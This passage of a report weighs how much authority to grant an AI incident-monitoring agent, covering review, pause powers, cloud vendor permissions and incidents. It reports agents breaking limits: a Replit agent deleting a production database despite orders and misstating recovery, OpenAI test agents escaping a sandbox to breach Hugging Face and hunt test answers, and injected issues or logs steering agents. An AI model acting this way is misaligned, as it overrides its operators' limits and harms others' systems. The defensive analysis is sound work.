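| Analysts without the agent | 14.4 | 3.4 | 17.8 |
| Analysts see every email and every verdict | 9.6 | 9.2 | 18.8 |
| Analysts see only what the agent judges malicious | 9.6 | 20 | 29.6 |

Analysts who trusted the agent too much still caught more than half of its wrong dismissals, but none would be caught if nobody reviewed the dismissed emails. At the payments company, an engineer could review every alert the agent dismisses if there are few alerts. If there are too many, the engineer could review a random sample of the dismissed alerts, plus every one that involves money leaving the company.

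### Experts, incentives and original evidence

Experiments outside security, with tasks less similar to an engineer's, suggest that expertise reduces this error, but not enough to rely on. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and online workers judged tutoring decisions with the help of AI labels. When the label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and the online workers 75.5%. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) found that misleading advice lowered performance by 17.2 percentage points among non-experts in an art task and by 7.1 points in a professional dermatology task. Because the tasks differed as well as the people, expertise may not explain the whole difference.

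Engineers who are told to be more sceptical may accept less wrong advice but also reject more correct advice. In the art task, people who performed better when the AI was misleading tended to do worse when it was right. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that participants switched to the AI's wrong answer in about a third of the cases where they had been right, and kept their own wrong answer in about half of the cases where the AI was right. Rejecting a correct warning about payouts may cost the company more than accepting a false one.

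AI advice seems to make people less willing to say that they don't know enough to act, which is sometimes the right response to a recommendation. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to advice that was usually wrong almost stopped participants from suspending judgement. They answered incorrectly more often, yet reported more confidence in their answers. Rewarding accuracy made them consult the AI less and answer more accurately, but it did not remove the effect. These results are modest support for making one named person responsible for each decision. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a security team in which the agent investigates an alert and drafts a report, but an analyst must close the ticket and answer for the decision, even if the agent's information was false.

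Seeing the original evidence may help more. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos with an assistant that sometimes deceived them, and most accepted its answers. Among those who had watched the relevant part of the video, accuracy fell by only 9.4% for short videos and 5.1% for long ones, compared with people who had no assistant. Those who watched may have been more careful to begin with, but the result is still a reason to show engineers the original log lines above the agent's explanation.

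Offering alternatives is less promising. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two best answers to each question. They adopted the model's suggestion in 77.0% of cases when it was right and in 61.0% when it was wrong.

### What an approval rate can and cannot show

A company can judge how well its engineers review an agent's requests by the share of wrong requests they approve, which it can measure only if it knows which requests were wrong. The overall approval rate means little. If 5 of 100 requests are wrong, an engineer who approves everything has a rate of 100% and a perfect reviewer has a rate of 95%, and the company could easily fail to tell them apart from a month's records.

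Bono's method would work here. The payments team could occasionally insert a false recommendation, such as dismissing a rise in refunds staged in a test system, and record whether the engineer catches it. The executor would have to recognise these false recommendations and refuse to carry them out. The tests would take some of the engineers' time, and too many would teach them to suspect a test whenever the agent recommends something unusual.

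### Must a person always be involved?

At a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, two US government officials disagreed about how much human involvement AI tools need (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat, senior adviser to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, said that a human "has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, questioned whether agencies could sustain that at every step, given staff cuts and limited contractor support. He favoured letting the tools do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring of the networks.

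The two agree more than this suggests. Rojas would not give an agent his own privileges, because he thinks today's models are not mature enough. Phogat wants agencies to define policies and workflows before they start. Neither offered data on how well people catch an agent's mistakes or how long they take.

The evidence supports Phogat's rule well for actions that nobody can undo. Even analysts given a false verdict caught the error more often than not, and stopping one payout could save enough to cover a year of reviews. But his rule assumes that a person is available and paying attention, and both become less likely as requests increase. An agency that requires approval for everything but has too few staff will get either long queues or careless approvals.

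Rojas's approach suits work that does no harm if it goes wrong, such as reading logs and drafting reports. It works less well for a payout, because monitoring would reveal the mistake only after the money had gone. His argument also depends heavily on restricted privileges. An agent with little authority needs little supervision, but a person continuously monitoring an agent with an administrator key can still react only at the speeds described above.

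Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal added at the same event that the people responsible for an agent need a way to stop it. The payments company should have one, but it would stop only the agent. An attacker who stole the payment provider's API secret by another route would keep sending payouts.

### Giving the agent a power to pause

A compromise is to let the agent pause a function temporarily but not move assets, change settings or resume the function, and to leave every other decision to people. The pause stops losses of thousands of dollars a minute, which gives the engineer time to wake up, read the logs and carefully decide whether the agent was right.

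OpenZeppelin's Defender could trigger a pause automatically, while other services leave that step to a person. In November 2025, the monitoring company Hypernative detected an attack on the exchange Balancer, and Balancer's team then triggered a pause. In a 2024 proposal that Elem and Talmon cite, the lending service Liqwid gave its core team a switch that needs one signature and should halt part of the system within 5 to 15 minutes. A separate group can also trigger a pause, but this needs four signatures and is slower.

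A pause should cover only as much as is needed to stop the loss. In Elem and Talmon's data, interventions on particular accounts or features took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 114 for those that stopped a whole service or network. Average containment success was similar, at 43.5% for the narrower interventions and 40.4% for the broader ones. However, people may have chosen the narrower interventions for incidents that were easier to isolate.

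A pause can also be too narrow. During the Balancer attack, the company behind the Sonic blockchain froze the suspected attacker's addresses within two hours. The freeze blocked direct transfers but not signed approvals that let another address collect the money, and 78.5% of the funds were lost. If the payments agent could pause only refunds, an attacker could switch to payouts. The agent should be able to pause both together while card payments continue to come in.

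The agent can pause outgoing payments through a tool that takes no arguments, while a separate executor holds the provider's API secret and performs only that operation. The agent doesn't need the secret, and its power is far narrower than a required signing share would give it.

Each pause needs a time limit, or one triggered by a false alarm on a holiday weekend could last until Monday. The limit has to be longer than people usually take to respond. If half of all responses take more than 30 minutes, a 30-minute pause would expire in half of the incidents before anyone had looked. Two hours might be reasonable for outgoing payments, since most recipients can wait that long.

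The power may also expire before it is needed, as happened at Balancer. Its team could pause older pools only during a fixed period, which was meant to reassure users that nobody would hold this power for ever. By November 2025 that period had ended for some pools, and an attack on them succeeded. Newer pools with the same weakness were still within their period, and pausing them contained the loss. Elem and Talmon recommend ending a pause power only after the service has reached a security milestone, such as a long period in which people paid to find flaws have found nothing critical. They also suggest requiring regular reauthorisation for committees with emergency powers. The payments company could review the agent's power every quarter, but it should make sure that a missed review does not end the power.

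Only a person should be able to end a pause early. If the agent could resume payments, an attacker who steered it could undo the protection in one step. At least two people should hold the permission, so that one engineer's absence does not prolong a false pause. Resuming should also be simple. MakerDAO, a lending service, had an emergency shutdown that would have closed everyone's positions and returned their collateral. Its successor, Sky, has retired it. Elem and Talmon point to the difficulty of unwinding so much and the risk that someone would trigger the shutdown maliciously.

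The engineer can also make a mistake when deciding to resume payments. A steered agent could pause them and then argue convincingly that the alarm was false, so the engineer should check the list of outgoing payments directly before resuming.

### Abuse by false alarms

An attacker who cannot steal from the company may still want to stop it from paying people. The attacker could plant log text describing a wave of fraudulent payouts to persuade the agent to pause payments, and could repeat this every night. Engineers would also learn from the repeated false alarms to resume payments without checking, which might be the attacker's real aim.

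The executor can limit false pauses by accepting a pause request only when a fixed measurement supports it, such as outgoing payments above three times the usual rate for that hour. Text in a log cannot change that measurement. But the agent then cannot pause payments during an attack that keeps the rate normal, and an attacker with many customer accounts could raise the rate by making real refund requests. The executor can also allow the agent only one pause until an engineer restores its ability to pause. This prevents a long series of pauses, but an attacker could use up the pause with a false alarm and then begin the theft. The engineer should therefore restore the ability as part of resuming payments.

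Accurate detection reduces accidental false alarms. *DeFiFusion* (Cao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that programs that examine only transactions tend to mistake ordinary market swings for manipulation. Its detector also reads the smart contract's code. It found 222 of 225 real price manipulation attacks with a precision of 96.10%, which implies about nine false alarms, or 4% of all its alarms. In live use, even a small error rate could make most alarms false, because a live market produces far more harmless transactions for each attack than a test set is likely to contain. The company should run the agent for some months with its pause function disconnected and count how often it would have paused.

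### What the pause is worth

Elem and Talmon propose choosing an emergency mechanism with a formula that adds the ongoing harm from concentrating power in a few hands, the expected losses before containment, and the disruption the intervention causes. They concede that nobody can estimate the first with much confidence. They also treat the disruption as the same however long the pause lasts, which seems wrong for a company whose customers are waiting for refunds.

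A simpler version for the payments company replaces the standing cost with a chance of misuse and counts false pauses separately:

yearly net value = (incidents × loss per minute × minutes saved) − (false pauses × cost of each) − (chance of misuse × loss from misuse)

Suppose that the company has four incidents a year in which it loses $2,000 a minute. An engineer would stop the loss after 30 minutes, and the agent can do so after one, which saves 29 minutes. All of these figures are invented, apart from the 30 minutes, which matches the median for key holders. The pause is then worth

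4 × $2,000 × 29 = $232,000 a year

Suppose also that the agent pauses wrongly ten times a year at a cost of $5,000 each, and that there is a 5% yearly chance that someone misuses the power and causes a loss of $20,000. The costs are

10 × $5,000 + 0.05 × $20,000 = $51,000 a year

The company gains $181,000 a year and should grant the pause. An administrator key could stop the same losses. With the same number of false actions and the same chance of misuse, but $20 million at stake, it costs

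10 × $5,000 + 0.05 × $20,000,000 = $1,050,000 a year

The company should therefore withhold the key. The next table shows how much each input would have to change on its own to reverse each answer.

| Input | Assumed value | The pause stops being worth granting | The key starts being worth more than it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents a year | 4 | Below 0.9 | Above 18 |
| Loss per minute | $2,000 | Below $440 | Above $9,050 |
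| Minutes saved | 29 | Below 6.4 | Above 131 |
| False actions a year | 10 | Above 46 | Never, even at zero |
| Cost of each false action | $5,000 | Above $23,100 | Never, even at zero |
| Yearly chance of misuse | 5% | Never, even at 100% | Below 0.91% |
| Loss from one misuse | $20,000 for the pause, $20 million for the key | Above $3.64 million | Below $3.64 million |

The minutes saved are the easiest input to get wrong. If a company already had a switch like Liqwid's and a person who reliably used it within five minutes, letting the agent pause would save only four minutes. The benefit would be $32,000, and the company would do better to leave pausing to that person. Several moderate changes can also reverse the result together, even if none would alone. With two incidents a year, 15 minutes saved and 20 false pauses, the benefit falls to $60,000 and the cost rises to $101,000.

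The example assumes that a pause stops the whole loss. If it stopped only 38%, the containment figure for key holders, the benefit would be about $88,000, which still exceeds the cost. The example also uses an average loss per minute, but in Elem and Talmon's data, fewer than 50 incidents caused about 80% of the losses from attacks that an emergency mechanism could have addressed. A company that estimates its losses from a few quiet years will probably undervalue the pause, and may also underestimate what an attacker could do with the key.

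If a company's engineers take three hours to respond at night, either the key or the pause would let the agent save 179 minutes per incident, a benefit of $1,432,000 a year. That is more than the key's cost of $1,050,000, but the pause costs only $51,000. The key would be better only if the agent could also use it to prevent another $999,000 of losses a year, or about $250,000 per incident, that would continue while outgoing payments were paused.

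## Deployed agents: documented permissions, surveys and incidents

A few organisations have published enough to show what they withhold from their agents. One is the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, where visiting scientists run experiments at stations called beamlines. Software moves each beamline's motors, shutters and detectors, so a wrong command can damage equipment or ruin a measurement.

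### Drafting and acting at an X-ray laboratory

*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that handle this risk differently. AutoPILOT is a chat panel in B-PILOT, a program for building and queuing measurement plans. Its tools look up which devices and plans a beamline has. The agent answers questions about them and drafts commands. The scientist reviews each command before queuing or running it. B-PILOT works fully without the panel, so losing the connection to the language model would not stop an experiment.

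AutoPILOT fits the advisory pattern well, but it was still under development for three sectors of the facility when the paper appeared, so there are no results yet. It also runs inside the program that queues the plans. The separation therefore seems to depend on the agent's short list of tools more than on separate credentials.

BAIT MCP, which the facility has deployed, is a tool server that any agent program can connect to. Six of its 11 tools only read or list information. The other five change a device's value, run a plan immediately or control the queue, and they act as soon as the agent calls them. Du and colleagues left human approval to the program that runs the agent, because separate approval rules in every tool server would become inconsistent and the operator would not see them. They warn that an agent program without its own approval step will move hardware with no review.

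The server has one limit that doesn't depend on the agent. A request to change a device uses the same single slot that runs measurement plans, so the control software refuses it while a plan is running. This prevents an agent from moving a motor during a scan, but not between scans. The limit also doesn't prevent a clash with an operator who moves the motor by hand.

A laboratory that wanted only advice could offer the six reading tools through a separate server. Du and colleagues recommend a stronger restriction, a gateway to the control system that gives agents read-only access to a named set of channels. A script that bypassed the tool server would still have to go through the gateway, and changing the agent's code would not remove the restriction.

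The facility's accelerator staff use another platform, Osprey, and two of their cases differ in the access the agent needed for a diagnosis. In one, the agent searched two years of archived data to find which beam position monitors failed most often, so that staff could repair them first. This required only read access to the archive. In the other, the agent was looking for the source of an unwanted 60 Hz motion in the beam. The power supplies' current readings change too fast to archive continuously, so the agent had to set up and trigger a new recording. It found one supply with a much stronger 60 Hz signal than the others, and staff have scheduled an inspection.

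In the second case, stored data could not provide the diagnosis. But the agent needed only permission to start a recording, which is much narrower than permission to change a magnet's current. A typed tool could grant the first permission without the second.

Du and colleagues also recommend read-only diagnosis for the facility's networks and Linux machines, with an administrator responsible for any change. This is advice for future systems, and they have not measured how well it works. They also recommend that the agent's records distinguish a search that found nothing from one it had no permission to make, which would help any agent with narrow access. If the payments agent could not read a new service's logs, it would then report that, and the engineer would not wrongly conclude that the logs showed no problem.

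### How one commercial agent's permissions grew in 2026

AWS DevOps Agent investigates incidents in the cloud accounts of Amazon's customers. AWS stated in its June 2026 security documentation that the agent's tools could not change resources, except by opening tickets and support cases. AWS listed this limit as one of its protections against prompt injection, since planted text could not make the agent modify a customer's systems. The agent also could not alter the journal of its own actions. It did not filter personal data from its summaries, so customers had to remove that data from their logs.

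The agent's read access grew throughout this period. AWS maintains a standard policy for the agent, and customers who attach it receive each new version automatically. Takayama (2026), in *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026*, counted nine versions between 26 March and 2 July, one of them identical to the version before it. Later versions let the agent read security findings, individual log events and more of the customer's data catalogue. None of these additions is alarming, but a customer's review of the policy in March would have been out of date by July. The payments company could attach its own copy of the policy and decide on each addition, though some investigations would fail when its copy fell behind.

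AWS also limits what the agent can do, whatever permissions a customer attaches to its role (a set of permissions that a program can take on). Takayama tested this limit by giving the role a full administrator policy and asking the agent to count recent entries in an audit log. The agent found the right table and scanned about 6.25 GB of data, but the query failed because the agent could not write to the storage area where the result had to be saved. The limit worked even though the role's permissions were very careless, but it also blocked a harmless question. Letting the agent write to a storage area used only for query results would have been enough to answer it.

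AWS has raised the limit on the agent's permissions. According to its *What's new*, from 5 August customers could let the agent decrypt data and perform any action in AWS's general read-only policy, though they have to add these permissions themselves. A team that added them during a difficult incident might give the agent access to passwords, because applications often keep passwords in encrypted settings.

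On 25 August AWS added "directed actions", which let the agent change resources when an operator asks it to and are off by default. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, found that turning them on requires registering a second role for the agent's actions and enabling a setting. An operator must then approve each change. AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation, which must be on its list of supported operations. Even with approval, the agent refuses some operations, including deleting resources and changing the limits on its own permissions.

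Takayama tried two repairs. In the first, somebody had removed a firewall rule that a database needed. Despite its write access, the agent could only diagnose the problem and advise, because restoring the rule was not on AWS's list of operations. In the second, a network route was missing. The agent asked for approval and added the route, and the application recovered. An advisory agent could have diagnosed both faults.

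The role that AWS supplies for these actions allows far more than any single approved operation requires. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) allows every action on every resource except in nine services, which mostly manage identities and accounts, and it still allows eight lookups in those services. The policy therefore allows reading stored secrets, deleting databases, and changing the code of existing programs, some of which may hold the identity permissions that the policy leaves out.

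AWS describes the role as a ceiling that the agent never reaches. That is true as long as AWS's software correctly narrows each set of temporary credentials. A customer can limit the damage from a mistake in that software by writing a narrower policy. If the payments company wanted the agent to restart services, it could register a role that allows only restarts.

A customer can also give the agent write access outside AWS without turning on directed actions. A customer who connects the agent to GitHub through a custom app chooses either read-only access or read and write access. Customers can also add their own tool servers, and AWS makes them responsible for checking that those servers are read-only. An agent that cannot change a program in the cloud account might still be able to change the program's source code, which deployment software may then install. The team has to include these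 connections when it works out the agent's effective authority.

### What Azure's agent can change

Azure SRE Agent does similar work for Microsoft's cloud customers. When creating the agent, a customer chooses the Reader or Privileged permission level and selects the resource groups it covers. Microsoft's *Manage permissions* describes a second setting, the run mode, which controls whether the agent acts automatically or waits for approval. The run mode is independent of the permission level, so a customer can create a Privileged agent that makes repairs without approval.

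| | Azure, Reader | Azure, Privileged | AWS, actions off | AWS, actions on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Resources, logs and metrics in the selected groups | The same | Settings, logs and metrics that its role covers | The same |
| What it can change with its ordinary credentials | Alerts and monitoring settings | The same, and many of the resources in those groups | Tickets and support cases | The same |
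| What else it can change | Whatever an administrator lets it do with borrowed credentials | The same | Nothing in the AWS account | Supported operations, one approval at a time, through a second role |
| How a customer widens its access | Adding groups, or raising the level | Adding groups | Adding read permissions, or turning actions on | Widening the second role |

With actions off, the AWS agent is closer to a pure adviser than the Azure agent at its Reader level. The difference matters most for the alerting system, because the Azure agent can close alerts at either of its permission levels. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* also warns that customers can remove the agent's access to whole resource groups but cannot remove individual permissions. A company that chose the Azure agent could send its payout and treasury alerts through a separate system that the agent cannot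 reach.

### The vendors' advice to their own customers

In its guidance on agent identities, Microsoft recommends separate roles, or at least separate tools, for gathering evidence and making repairs, and an extra approval for deletions, exports and changes to privileges. It also describes how teams lose this separation. They give an agent a broad Reader role because its first task only requires reading. Later they want the agent to fix the problems it finds, so they add write access to the same agent without redesigning the role, and nobody reviews the result.

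Microsoft's own product follows this advice only at the Reader level, where the agent reads with its own identity and usually needs an administrator's credentials to make a repair. At the Privileged level, the agent uses the same identity to read and to make repairs.

AWS DevOps Agent has separate roles for reading and writing, but AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* does not call for them. It recommends a fixed upper limit on the permissions of the agent's role, with temporary credentials for each task that expire after 15 to 60 minutes. Without temporary credentials, the role chosen at set-up applies to everything the agent does, as AWS explains for agents on its AgentCore hosting service.

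The same guidance warns against widening permissions whenever an agent reports an access error. A team under pressure during an incident is likely to do this, and the extra access tends to stay in place afterwards. Expiry dates help because someone has to request the access again to keep it.

AWS advises customers to generate policies from records of the access an agent has used. This advice needs more care for a monitoring agent, because investigating unusual incidents will often require access that the agent didn't use last month. Past use was also a poor guide in the experiment by Luo and colleagues.

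In its instructions for limiting DevOps Agent, AWS warns that an agent with too little read access may miss causes in supporting systems such as networks and databases. An agent that could read only the application's own logs would have struggled to find the missing route in Takayama's test. For the payments company, this supports broad read access to network settings, which contain few secrets, and narrow access to customer records and stored settings.

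### Three surveys from companies that sell access controls

Vendor documentation shows what access customers can withhold from agents, but not whether they do. Three surveys from 2026, all by companies that sell access-control products, suggest that many customers withhold little.

| Sponsor | Who or what it covered | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| 1Password | 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms, in May and June 2026 | 71% said their agents can reach sensitive information; 40% of developers give agents persistent access |
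| Token Security | "Agentic chatbots", with no sample size given | 65.4% had never been used since their creation but still had live credentials |
| JumpCloud | 800 IT leaders in the UK and US | 25% of organisations require human review before high-risk AI actions, compared with 40% six months earlier |

In the 1Password survey, reported in Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, agents at about four in ten organisations had reached data that nobody had approved. Some 47% of developers had seen an agent take an unintended action after following instructions hidden in a web page, document, email or tool output. These figures suggest that planted text, as used in the log experiments, is a practical problem, although the survey gives no figure for how many of those actions caused harm.

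Among developers who use agents, 33% said their company had suffered a breach or security incident tied to "overprivileged non-human identities". That phrase covers ordinary service accounts and scripts as well as AI agents, so this is not an incident rate for agents. The figure also relies on each developer's judgement about the cause, and two developers at the same firm could have reported the same incident.

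In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, Token Security's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, compares unused chatbots to the forgotten service accounts that companies have had for years, and says that 51% of the chatbots' external actions use hard-coded credentials. An unused chatbot with a live credential is a clear case for removal because nobody loses anything. But readers cannot tell how common the problem is elsewhere without knowing how many chatbots Token Security examined and whose they were.

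JumpCloud's figures appear in *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*, an ITPro article by a JumpCloud manager. If both surveys questioned about 800 randomly chosen people, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.5 points, and the fall in human review would be too large to be chance. It is less certain that the two groups were alike and understood "high-risk" in the same way.

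Even if the percentage really fell, the fall could reflect either weaker or stronger safety. Some companies may have stopped reviewing dangerous actions because there were too many requests, which would make them less safe. Others may have removed the dangerous permissions, which would make them safer and leave nothing to review.

None of these surveys can show whether withholding a credential prevents incidents. That would require comparing similar companies that grant different permissions and counting incidents the same way at each. Companies with good logs also notice more incidents, so a careful company could appear worse than a careless one. The sponsors all benefit from alarming results, which is a reason to treat the numbers as rough, though not as false.

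### Replit's deleted database

Detailed accounts of single incidents show more clearly which permission mattered. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, which hosts software projects. He reported that the agent had deleted his live database after he told it to make no more changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent working in development had deleted production data and said this should never have been possible.

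The agent needed a development database to build and test the application. It could also reach the production database, and it destroyed data there despite an instruction not to change anything. If the agent had held no credential for the production database, the same mistake would have destroyed only test data. Replit reached the same conclusion and began separating development and production databases automatically.

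A coding agent needs write access, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an advisory agent would delete something. But a payments agent with the application's own database login would be in the same position as Lemkin's agent, since only an instruction would stop it from deleting customer records. In Shah's log-injection experiment, such an instruction helped a great deal, but its effect depended on the model.

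Lemkin also reported that the agent told him the data could not be restored, which turned out to be wrong. An adviser with no write access could make the same false statement, and an engineer who believed it might rebuild a database by hand while a good backup was available. Withholding credentials does not prevent this, so the payments company's engineers need to check the backups themselves.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

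In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were meant to stay in an isolated environment, where they could get software packages only through a restricted service. Instead, they reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nicolas Blank, chief technology officer of the consultancy NBConsult, summarised OpenAI's preliminary account for IT-Online. According to that account, the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in the package service, then used stolen credentials and further flaws to look for the answers to their test.

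Blank argues that this was as much a failure of identity and access as a technical one, because permissions determined where the agents could go once they were out. He is partly right, since narrower credentials on the systems the agents reached would probably have limited the damage. But a review of the agents' own credentials would have missed the danger, because nobody had granted them access to Hugging Face. The calculation of effective authority traces what credentials permit, so it can miss routes that an unknown flaw opens.

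The access to withhold was therefore the live connection to the package service. OpenAI could have installed the packages before the test and left the environment without any connection. The agents would then have lacked any package not installed in advance, which would have made the test less realistic. A group of agents this capable might also have found another way out, so one restriction is less certain to have changed the outcome here than in Replit's case.

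These agents attempted attacks because their task called for it, so the incident is a poor guide to how likely a monitoring agent is to break out, but its lesson about network connections is more useful. Some operations agents now run code in a similar environment. AWS's *Document history* records that in July 2026 AWS DevOps Agent gained a sandbox for its investigations, with a customer-controlled list of allowed outside addresses and an option to install packages in advance. Calls from the sandbox to AWS are read-only. A customer that installs the packages beforehand and leaves the address list empty removes most of the routes an attacker could use, and gives up only the agent's ability to fetch things during an investigation.

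### Failures in agents that only read

Two smaller cases are closer to advisory work. ITPro describes a demonstration in which security researchers manipulated GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system that runs agents on software projects. As in the 2025 GitHub incident that Ganesan describes, an agent read an issue and then published information from private repositories. The agent's job was to read and comment, much like an adviser's. Withholding either its access to private repositories or its permission to post publicly would have prevented the leak. The payments agent avoids combining private access with public posting if it can report only to the on-call channel.

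The other case involved no attacker. A respondent to the 1Password survey, who runs IT operations at a mid-sized company, said that an agent with overly broad permissions had taken data from the wrong system. The company's reports were inaccurate until staff traced the error, which took a while. The account is anonymous and unverified, but it shows how unnecessary read access can make an agent's advice less reliable. For example, if the payments agent could read an old test copy of the refund records as well as the live ones, it might count refunds from the test copy. Withholding access to that copy would prevent the mistake.

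A second respondent described a major outage caused by an agent using an expired credential. Nobody knew until systems failed, and finding the cause took a long time because the company had almost no logs for its non-human accounts. Expiry dates are a standard part of least privilege, but they can cause outages like this one when nobody manages them.

An expired credential is more likely to stop an advisory agent's warnings than to cause an outage. The agent would keep running but could no longer read the payment logs, and the engineers might take the lack of warnings to mean all was well. Du and colleagues recommend monitoring whether an agent is collecting evidence, as well as whether it is running. The payments company could have a separate program check every few minutes that the agent has read a recent log entry, and page an engineer if it has not.
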